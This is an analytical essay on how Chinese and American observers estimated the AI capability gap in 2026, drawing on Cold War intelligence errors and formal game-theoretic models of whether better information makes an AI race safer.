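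By late autumn the outlook had worsened again. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because Washington had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese customers. It cited a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed releases for lack of advanced chips. If that is right, Lin's complaint in January was an accurate warning, though it concerned research and the delays affected products.

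### State media and academics

State media were more optimistic than the panel even in January. Liu reports that President Xi Jinping, in his televised New Year address ten days before the summit, said Chinese AI models were "racing ahead" and praised breakthroughs in domestic chips. Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* records a state television discussion of why Chinese models were becoming a foundation for AI around the world, which took their success for granted. Wang Qian, a company founder, said people used to doubt that China had enough talent, but most now accepted that it was comparable to America in talent and frontier research. He acknowledged gaps in computing power and chips.

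The academics at the January summit did not estimate the gap in months. Yang Qiang, a professor in Hong Kong, compared AI with the internet, which began in America but produced world-leading Chinese services such as WeChat. He expected China to do especially well in consumer products. Zhang Bo, a senior Tsinghua professor and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, closed the meeting by discussing whether AI might become conscious and who should take responsibility for it. He thought the most important task was to govern researchers and users, more than the machines.

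This is a small group, and professors at a university that co-hosted the event with an AI company don't speak for state research institutes. Tang worked in both academia and industry, which makes it difficult to separate academic opinion from industry interests.

### Military writers and senior officials

The Chinese military articles described earlier treat American models mainly as tools and threats. They are too old to show what the military thinks of Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, and their concerns about forged documents and unreliable tools are little evidence of how the military rates America's lead today.

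Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, discussed American models in an article in September 2026, shortly before Xi was due to visit Washington. According to The Korea Times, he named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could make it easier to find and "weaponize" software flaws. He warned that certain countries and groups could now "execute complex hacking tasks". He also feared that "hostile forces" would use AI to threaten China's political system, for example by spreading faked videos.

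Chen's warning shows that a senior security official takes American hacking capabilities seriously, but not that he thinks China is behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, has similar abilities, so Chen may have chosen American examples for political reasons. His ministry also has an interest in stressing foreign threats because it is responsible for catching foreign spies. American security agencies have the same interest when they warn about Chinese models.

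After American agencies accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, Beijing said America was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". On this account, Washington is trying to keep its commercial advantage by blocking others, including through export controls. The claim helps Beijing defend its companies, so it is poor evidence of what officials believe in private.

Chinese leaders seem to agree on how to respond to American AI progress. The Korea Times reports that they want China to develop AI faster and rely on its own technology, while controlling the risks and building a global framework for governing AI. Someone could support that policy whether they thought China was two months or two years behind.

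### How candid the January speakers were

The most obvious reason to doubt the speakers in January is that they had an interest in getting more chips. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cites an analyst who suggested that they were trying to persuade Beijing to allow purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington had recently approved for sale. The moderator also ended the panel by asking for more money and compute, so that young researchers could use chips for three to five years.

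If this was lobbying, it may have had some effect. According to Liu, Reuters soon reported that Beijing had given DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent conditional approval to buy some H200s. Yao's company also wanted chips, yet he was the most optimistic company speaker on the panel. Wanting chips explains why the speakers emphasised the shortage, but independent estimates confirm that America has far more compute, so the shortage was real.

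Tang had good reason to sound more confident than he did. Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong that week, raising $560 million, and his warning that China might be falling further behind could have worried the new shareholders. That makes the warning more credible than a private company's complaint would be, although "Intelligence Efficiency" gave investors a reason to think that a company with less compute could still win.

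Lin seems to have felt some pressure to be positive. He remarked that speakers at such an event were not supposed to "pour cold water over everything". On 27 January, an official Alibaba Cloud account published excerpts from the more cheerful state television discussion. Alibaba could have agreed with both Lin, its technical lead, and the broadcast, since both named computing power as a weakness. But a foreign reader who saw only Lin's remarks would get a very different impression of the company's view from one who saw only the broadcast.

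Censorship doesn't seem to have prevented people from saying that America was ahead, possibly because blaming foreign chip restrictions supports the government's case for self-reliance. A transcript of the summit circulated online in China. Two days after the summit, *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026), from the major Chinese business publication Caixin, reported the speakers' warning about the gap. It would be riskier to blame the government's own policies. Tang came closest to doing so, suggesting that the state could help by improving the business environment and giving talented people more time for research.

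### Comparison with American estimates

The table sets Chinese statements beside the closest American or British measurements.

| Date in 2026 | Chinese statement | American or British measurement |
|---|---|---|
| January | Tang: the gap might be widening | Epoch: seven months on average since 2023, about eight in December 2025 |
| April | DeepSeek: three to six months behind on reasoning tests | CAISI: about eight months |
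| Summer | Zhao: a repeatable system for models close to the frontier | UK AISI: open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones |
| October to November | China Daily: a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record | Epoch: six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 |

Tang's claim is the easiest to compare with later evidence. UK AISI estimated a shorter open-weight lag in the summer of 2026 than in 2025, which suggests that the public gap narrowed after he spoke. That would count against his claim if he meant released models. If he meant unreleased ones, AISI's estimates can't disprove it, and METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up since October 2025 gives it some support.

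People in both countries tend to stress the other side's strength. Qian observes that evaluations over the previous year consistently placed China behind, yet Americans kept describing China as "catching up" or possibly winning. She attributes this partly to the lasting shock of DeepSeek's R1, which left people wondering whether China had a hidden advantage that benchmarks missed. Tang had a similar worry about America's closed models, with better grounds, because American companies are known to hold strong models back, while evidence of hidden Chinese models is scarce.

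In both countries, people who wanted their own side to move faster could use these worries to make their case. NDTV reports that after K3's release, David Sacks argued that America must not slow its companies down with excessive regulation. Chinese laboratory leaders cited America's lead when they asked for compute and more freedom to do research.

These public statements do not show what Chinese intelligence agencies tell the country's leaders. Xi may have read a secret estimate that differs from both Tang's warning and China Daily's 3 percent. Beijing's chip policy may be a clue, but it is ambiguous. In mid-2026 Beijing was still steering companies away from the H200s that Washington had cleared for sale. This could mean that it was not alarmed about a widening gap, or that it expected a long competition and would accept falling further behind for a few years while China's own chipmakers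 improved.

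## Overestimating and underestimating a rival

American officials misjudged other countries' secret programmes several times in the twentieth century. They greatly overestimated German progress on an atomic bomb and Soviet progress on long-range missiles, but the first Soviet atomic test and the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme surprised them. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why capable people make mistakes in both directions, and most of his explanations also apply to AI.

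### How the errors arise

People tend to see what they expect, as Jervis (1968) argues in *Hypotheses on Misperception*. He cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people playing cards, some in the wrong colour, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise the odd cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. An American who is sure that China is far behind may attribute a Chinese AI model's high test score to leaked questions or copying, while someone who is sure that China will win may treat the same score as proof that they are right.

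Jervis doesn't consider this irrational. Every theory conflicts with some evidence, and an analyst who dropped a well-supported view whenever an odd report came in would never hold one for long. He finds that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler in the 1930s, fitted new facts into his existing opinion much as Neville Chamberlain did. Being right is therefore weak evidence that someone weighed the facts well. But Jervis thinks leaders more often change their minds too slowly than too quickly, especially when contrary evidence arrives piece by piece and they can explain each piece away.

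Governments also plan for the worst case. Jervis thinks leaders generally see other states as more hostile than they are, partly because treating a doubtful rival as dangerous feels like "playing it safe". He concedes that this may make sense if the opposite mistake would cost more. Let p be the probability that a rival is strong, U the cost of treating a strong rival as weak, and O the cost of treating a weak rival as strong. A government should prepare for a strong rival if:

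p × U > (1 − p) × O, or p > O / (O + U)

If underestimating a rival would do nine times as much harm as overestimating it, the government should prepare whenever the probability that the rival is strong is above 10 percent. But officials would be wrong to say, on that basis, that the rival is probably strong. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that preparations will frighten the rival into working faster.

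Leaders often assume that a rival thinks as they do. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis describes how the British in the 1930s feared that Germany would destroy London at the start of a war. They overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25 because they extrapolated from a few raids in the First World War. They also expected Germany to rely on bombing cities, as their own air force favored, but the German air force existed mainly to support ground troops.

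Graylin sees a similar mistake with AI. He argues that Washington believes it is in a race to AGI, while Chinese companies focus on spreading "good enough" AI through the economy. The difference is probably smaller than he suggests, since the laboratory leaders who met in Beijing in January 2026 clearly wanted to reach the frontier too.

Outsiders also tend to think a rival is more centralised than it is, because they see its final decisions but not the arguments beforehand. Graylin says Washington treats Chinese AI as a single project directed by the state, even though the companies are competing with each other to survive. MiniMax earns roughly 70 percent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and Z.ai earns over 60 percent from installing models on business customers' own machines. He accepts that Beijing can still direct these companies when it thinks critical interests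 are at stake.

Institutions sometimes benefit from a particular estimate of a rival's strength. Jervis notes that the Royal Air Force produced much of the intelligence on German bombing, and that its existence as a separate service depended on the belief that bombing cities was decisive. Politicians who wanted to conciliate Hitler could use the high figures to show that war would cost too much, while their opponents could use them to argue for rearmament, and nobody produced a competing study. OpenAI and Nvidia had similar reasons to stress China's strength in 2025.

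Silence can lead to either error, because a rival with nothing to hide can look the same as one that hides things well. How much silence means depends on how many traces the suspected programme would leave. Suppose observers can see a share c of the places where traces might be, and the programme would leave n traces scattered at random. The chance that they miss all of them is:

(1 − c)ⁿ

Observers who can see a fifth of a country would miss a single laboratory four times out of five, but they would miss all of 20 scattered missile bases only about once in 100 times. Finding nothing is therefore good evidence against a large, scattered programme but poor evidence against one internal AI model.

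### The German bomb and the missile gap

During the Second World War, Americans believed that Germany's atomic bomb project was well ahead of their own Manhattan Project, as the historian Houghton recounts. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial programme. The fear persisted partly because the Americans were judging the project by the talent available to it, and Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate, was working for the Nazis.

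General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos to follow the Allied armies and seize documents, materials and scientists. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. The Allies needed an invasion to correct their overestimate, and the correction came almost two years late. The Manhattan Project continued, and the United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

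The "missile gap" was a belief that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles faster than the United States. It took hold after August 1957, when the Soviets announced their first successful test, and grew when they launched the Sputnik satellite in October. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 missiles ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The agencies soon lowered their forecasts, but they were still far too high. The table compares the forecasts approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets had, as given in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

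| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast of how many missiles the Soviets would have deployed by mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The American analysts had judged the missile itself fairly well, since they knew from test flights roughly how heavy and powerful it was. But they assumed that the Soviets would deploy a working missile in large numbers. The missile was cumbersome, needed enormous support facilities and used fuel that crews couldn't store in it for long, so the Soviets built only a few launchers and waited for better missiles.

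Soviet boasting contributed to the error. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and a CIA paper that June presented the claim as fact. The interests of the American armed services also contributed. In 1960 the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, forecast about 200 missiles for mid-1961, while the Army and Navy forecast about 50. British analysts forecast these missiles more accurately from much the same raw intelligence, so the Americans' assumptions must explain part of the error.

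By April 1960, an American working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the Soviet test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. The Air Force replied that the agencies were missing the evidence. The CIA's estimators also held that a lack of evidence did not show there were no missiles. That argument would have been fair for one hidden base, but it was much weaker for hundreds of launchers.

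The analysts also felt obliged to give numbers. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that wrote the estimates, drafted a note in February 1961 saying that the evidence was so fragmentary that he would have preferred to give none, but he thought the threat was too important to leave them out. Officials who ask for the AI gap in months put analysts in the same position.

American satellites, codenamed Corona, settled the matter. Their first successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The agencies didn't rely on his word alone, but by September the photographs supported him, and the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

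### The Soviet atomic test and biological weapons

Houghton writes that American scientists, military officers and intelligence analysts mostly agreed that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given Moscow details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. An estimate of how long Soviet scientists would need on their own was therefore bound to be too long. An analyst could make the same mistake about a Chinese AI company that trains its models on the outputs of American ones.

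Radioactive debris corrected the error within weeks. An American aircraft collected it over the North Pacific in early September, and President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. The Soviet government had not announced the test, so without such flights the United States might have kept planning for a first Soviet bomb in 1953.

Biological weapons leave fewer traces. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them and then expanded its programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible.

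Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, said the organisation had employed more than 30,000 people. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence that year. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, which may have made it harder for Americans to believe that Moscow valued them so highly. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a weapons factory could look like a vaccine factory, just as a data centre that trains AI models can look like one that serves customers.

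All four corrections relied on evidence that the rival had not chosen to publish, whereas most public estimates of AI progress rely on models and documents that companies chose to release.

### Was Chinese AI overrated in 2023?

On 19 September 2023 Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that American analysts were overestimating China's ability to deploy AI. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears*, his main evidence was that China lagged far behind America in adopting two related technologies, cloud computing and industrial software, and he expected AI to follow the same pattern.

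Ding also said that Chinese models were behind. ChatGPT beat them even on prompts written in Chinese, and he blamed the lag on censorship, a lack of computing power and reliance on Western companies for new ideas. Later data support him on the lag, since no Chinese model passed GPT-4 on Epoch's index until May 2024. But his claim of overestimation was mainly about how widely China would use AI, so a strong new Chinese model would not have refuted it.

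Evidence about use is now mixed. Graylin reports that ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has passed 100 million daily users and that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. Chinese AI is clearly popular, but some of those downloads were by foreign users, and a chatbot can be popular without changing how factories or hospitals work. Ding's analogy with cloud computing may still hold for industry.

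It is also hard to say how large the overestimate was. Historians can calculate the error in the missile forecasts because those gave numbers and dates, but vague fears that China would dominate AI can't be measured this way.

At another hearing on the same day, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told the House that she had no evidence China could make chips like the one in Huawei's new phone "at scale". The phone showed that China could make the chip, but outsiders still had to estimate how many it could make.

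### What people got wrong about DeepSeek

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many Americans concluded that they had underestimated China.

Part of the error was about capability. Anyone who still assumed the 14-month gap of May 2024 underestimated R1. But the R1 preview and the V3 report had already given outsiders and intelligence agencies good reason to revise that estimate.

Observers who expected Chinese companies to take a year to match OpenAI's o1 were more clearly wrong about speed, because R1 came out only four months after o1's preview.

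Before R1, few people outside the industry appreciated how efficiently DeepSeek trained its models. Within a week of R1's release, many were overestimating that efficiency, treating the $5.6 million cost of V3's final training run as the full price of catching up with America. Investors' fear that companies would need fewer Nvidia chips depended heavily on this mistake.

A good open-weight model like R1 makes it cheaper for Chinese businesses to use AI, but R1's launch didn't show how many would do so. It therefore didn't refute Ding's argument about deployment.

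Jervis thinks people are more likely to change their whole view of a rival when contrary evidence arrives all at once, although the new view can also be wrong. This helps explain the shock over R1. Observers could dismiss the preview as unfinished and V3 as an ordinary chatbot, but R1 came with free access, a startlingly low price and a famous rival to compare it with, all within a few days.

### What each error costs

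*Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) links misjudgements of a rival to arms races and pre-emptive strikes, but also to failures to prepare for war or deter an attack. The missile gap shows how expensive overestimation can be. Bird and Bird report that the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes after the Soviet successes of 1957. The dispute over the gap also led to the U-2 flight that Soviet forces shot down on 1 May 1960. The loss ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union before reconnaissance satellites were working.

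In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost every mental task, would defeat itself. If the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race assume, its rivals would have reason to attack before it finished. They could use cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. The competition would also push developers to build the system before they knew how to control it.

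Katzke and Futerman argue from their opponents' assumptions, so their argument is weaker if AI's military benefits arrive gradually. But a rival that wrongly believes the other side is about to win could still attack a project that is nowhere near success.

Safety testing could suffer well before then. Four weeks of testing would use up almost half of a two-month lead but only about an eighth of an eight-month one. A company that was eight months ahead but believed its lead was two months would have much more reason to cut the tests short.

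Underestimating a rival encourages complacency. A government that thinks China is years behind has little reason to pay for better security at AI companies, and the companies have little reason to accept security measures that slow their staff down. The government may also neglect defences. If officials had assumed in mid-2026 that open-weight Chinese models could not write serious attack code, GLM-5.3 would have left them with little time to repair vulnerable software.

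Underestimating a rival can also lead to a crash programme. Five months after the Soviet test of 1949, Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. After R1's release, American companies used the surprise to argue for lighter regulation. A government that wants to avoid panic therefore has reason to correct low estimates early, as well as high ones.

Jervis suggests that officials write down in advance what evidence would count against their view, so that they notice it when it appears. He also suggests giving someone the job of arguing the unpopular case, ideally someone who believes it, and keeping agencies from staking their budgets or identities on one picture of the rival. For AI, an analyst could record today's estimate of the gap, which release would change it, and by how much. Jervis warns that such measures take people away from other work and increase internal disagreement,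 but they are still cheap compared with a dozen weapons programmes.

### Deterring a rival with the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from using AI to seize dominance. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to seize control, for example by letting AI systems rapidly improve themselves, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected its rivals to sabotage any such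 attempt.

Katzke and Futerman treated the threat of attack as a danger of racing, while Hendrycks and his co-authors see it as a source of restraint. In both accounts, states must be able to see what their rivals are doing. If Washington can't tell that a Chinese project is close to success, it will act too late or not at all. If it mistakes ordinary research for a bid for dominance, it may attack without cause.

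Critics object that states can see a rival's data centres but not its better algorithms, and that a project could advance too quickly for a rival to notice in time. The public record gives them some support. V3 was trained on a small cluster, and Anthropic kept Model 2 secret for months, although foreign intelligence agencies may have known of it sooner. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, because they think a superintelligence project would be too large to keep secret and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. The second claim looks doubtful now that companies use the same models to serve customers and to speed up their own research.

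Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on espionage for the necessary view of a rival's projects. They also propose more openness, such as inspections in which AI systems confirm that a project respects agreed limits without revealing its code. Such inspections could help, but rivals would have to agree to them, and a state planning a bid for dominance would have the strongest reason to refuse.

Espionage would also produce false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a rival makes a real bid. Suppose also that spies would detect a bid 80 percent of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without a bid. Only about 30 percent of their alarms would be correct. A state that attacked at every alarm would usually hit a harmless project, and one that waited for more evidence might wait too long. Deterrence might still work, since a state considering a bid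 would know that its rivals could attack on mere suspicion. But a state with no such plans would face the same risk of attack, which weakens its incentive to hold back.

Companies need to protect their internal models from theft, but this security also hides their progress from the rivals whom the proposal expects to watch them. If American companies secured their laboratories and Beijing lost sight of their work, Chinese officials would have to guess at American progress, and the habits Jervis describes suggest they might well overestimate it.

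## Whether better information makes a race safer: models, games and experiments

Better information would correct many of the misjudgements that have driven arms programmes, but researchers using formal models disagree about whether it would make an AI race safer. In some models, rivals take more risks when they can see each other's progress, while in others they can't slow down together unless they can see it.

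### A race that one team wins

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

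A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team builds a safe AI, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the rival. Losing is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s. The rival therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if:

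s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the rival, so it chooses:

leader's safety = min(1, Δ / e)

If e = 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. With a lead of 0.8, the risk is only 20 percent. A leader with the smaller lead can't simply be more careful, because if it chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival could win with a level just under 0.3. That would give the rival almost a 30 percent chance of success instead of none.

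Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others. When teams know only their own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks. When they don't even know their own, they all choose the same safety level. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas. A higher μ means capability matters more and cutting safety matters less.

| Enmity e | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
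|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Suppose e = 1 and μ = 2, and the teams' capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team feels fairly secure, chooses a safety level of 0.9 and wins with a 10 percent risk of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team sees that it is only 0.1 ahead and lowers its safety level, which raises the risk to 90 percent. But if the weaker team's capability were 0.2, sharing the same information would cut the risk from 10 percent to zero. Here, sharing this information raises the average risk because close races are common enough to outweigh the lopsided ones.

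The safest case, in which nobody knows anything, was already somewhat implausible in 2013. The report defended it by arguing that AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. Companies now test their models constantly, so governments can't choose that kind of ignorance. They can choose only between the cases in the other two columns, where whether better information makes the race safer depends on how hostile the rivals are and how much cutting safety helps them.

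### When the stronger side can lose

In that model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck in a race between two states. Each state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level, but the chance of winning is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × performance lead))

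In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and m measures how decisive the race is. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m = 1, 77 percent if m = 6 and almost always if m = 30.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart. The laggard then has little to gain from cutting safety, and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If they find instead that they are close, both may cut safety to get ahead. Luck weakens this second effect more than the first. When luck plays little part in a close race, a small cut in safety could determine who wins, but when luck matters more, the same cut only slightly improves a state's chances. States that can see they are level therefore become much more careful as the role of luck grows.

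States that know only their own capability respond less to luck. The danger here comes from weak states that gamble because they assume they are behind, and a little more luck doesn't change their position much. In the paper's main example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, openness is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

Openness may not do much harm even above that point. When luck plays no part, the model reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas give a risk of about 49 percent in this example whether or not the states know each other's capabilities. The harm is larger when capabilities vary more, as in the table's third row.

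Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa kept its nuclear programme secret and did not set off a race. They also cite the missile gap as a case in which secrecy made a race worse.

These cases fit the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it and could have other explanations. South Africa had no close competitor racing it to a bomb, so openness might not have started a race either. The missile gap was a case of false information rather than missing information. If the Soviet Union had proved how few missiles it had, the United States would have had less reason to hurry.

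### Not knowing who is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race to superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent risk of losing control of the AI. The paper finds that a joint pause can serve both states' interests if they think losing control would be bad enough. It also suggests, as a conjecture for future work, that a pause would be more stable if states were less certain how far ahead or behind they were. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence.

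Their formulas support the conjecture in a simple case. Suppose one state has a lead that would give it an 88 percent chance of winning if both made the same choice. The laggard would then win 12 percent of the time by pausing along with the leader, but 38 percent of the time by secretly racing. It will keep to a pause only if it thinks losing control would be at least 3.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. (This assumes that winning is worth nothing to the loser and takes the paper's lower setting for uncertainty about the technology.)

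If neither state knew which was ahead, each would expect a 50 percent chance of winning by pausing and a 67 percent chance by racing. Racing would be much less tempting, and a pause would hold as long as losing control were at least 0.7 times as bad as winning was good.

Most observers in the United States and China think America is ahead and disagree about how far, so that kind of uncertainty doesn't describe the two countries. If the laggard knows it is behind, but not whether the gap is half or one and a half times as large as in the example, the figure falls only from 3.6 to 3.0. Hiding the size of the gap would therefore do little to sustain a pause.

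In this model a wide gap encourages the laggard to race, whereas in the others it makes both sides less inclined to race. This is because a state that races and loses causes no disaster in this model, so a laggard that will probably lose anyway adds little risk by racing, and it might win.

### Seeing a rival stop

All three models describe a single decision, but states and companies can watch each other and change course. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia studied this in two papers about competing companies and suggested that both might also apply to the United States and China.

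*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. Once the technology is dangerous enough, each firm would rather stop than continue alone. A firm that stops knows its rival will notice and do the same, so it loses little by stopping first.

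Now suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. The firm that stopped falls further behind until its rival notices, and the risk of disaster continues because the rival is still racing. If the expected delay is too long, stopping isn't worth it. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue until disaster, even though each would have stopped if the other had. This outcome is self-enforcing because neither firm can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

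The authors work out how fast detection must be in a simplified version of the model:

minimum detection rate = rα / (λ − α + β)

Here r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, α is the growth in profits from a firm's own progress, β is the loss from its rival's progress, and λ is the rate at which disaster strikes. In the example, r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, so the minimum is 1/15. Endless racing is self-enforcing only if news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive, even though a race would end in disaster after one period on average.

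At that threshold, news of a stop has only about a one in 16 chance of arriving before disaster. That is enough because a safe future is worth about 8.5 times as much as a short race in the example. Slow detection is therefore a smaller obstacle when the technology is very dangerous and both sides know it. Faster detection doesn't guarantee a good result, because each firm would still prefer the other to stop first. Both may hold out for a while, though not for long if news travels quickly.

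### Why faster detection can backfire

The result changes when firms don't trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may never stop. Two firms could still both stop on an agreed date, without either seeing the other stop, if each thought the other trustworthy enough.

But a firm could also continue past the date and wait for news that its rival had really stopped. When detection is slow, waiting means long exposure to disaster. Faster detection shortens that exposure, so both firms wait and neither stops. If detection becomes faster still, cooperation becomes possible in another way, because a firm can risk stopping first if it expects a trustworthy rival to notice quickly and follow.

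In the paper's example, a firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average, the two firms can stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they always race to disaster. If it takes less than 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

With the example's numbers, this harm occurs only if the chance that the rival would ever stop is between about 7 and 12 percent. Below that range, distrust already rules out a joint stop, so faster detection can't destroy one. Above it, as detection gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile before waiting becomes too tempting. For a less dangerous technology, with λ = 0.6, the formulas give a range of about 34 to 42 percent, a level of distrust that many American and Chinese officials might find reasonable. The effect could therefore matter in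 practice, but an adviser would have to be unlucky to recommend monitoring that was just fast enough to do harm.

### Hidden models and a joint slowdown

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause or speed up again at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, and firms can develop AI faster than that. Disaster can happen only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. Firms cooperate by pacing, which means advancing together at the speed of safety research.

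They then add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which a rival can't see the model. A firm that secretly races for a period L gains a lead of (1 − g) × L before anyone notices. If safety research moves at half of racing speed (g = 0.5) and the delay is six months, the firm gains three months' worth of racing. The rival can respond by racing too, but it never closes the gap, so the cheat keeps its advantage until a disaster happens. A longer delay makes the advantage larger and the slowdown harder to sustain.

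The delay a slowdown can survive depends on how dangerous racing is. The table applies the paper's formulas to simple, invented numbers. Firms discount the future by 30 percent a year, racing raises a firm's profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and safety research moves at half of racing speed. The risk of disaster is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research.

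| Yearly risk from racing ahead of safety | Longest delay that a slowdown can survive |
|---|---|
| 4 percent | None, even with no delay |
| 5.5 percent | 5 months |
| 7.5 percent | 2 years and 8 months |
| 9.5 percent | Almost 9 years |
| 11 percent | Any delay |

At low risk the firms race however well they can see each other, because racing leaves them better off than a joint slowdown. At high risk they can slow down even if models stay hidden for years. With these numbers, a delay of several months, like the known release delays of American companies, would matter only near the risk level below which the firms always race. If the firms cared more about beating each other, a slowdown would require shorter delays. Whatever the delay, neither firm gains by slowing down while the other races, so openness can make a slowdown possible but doesn't guarantee one.

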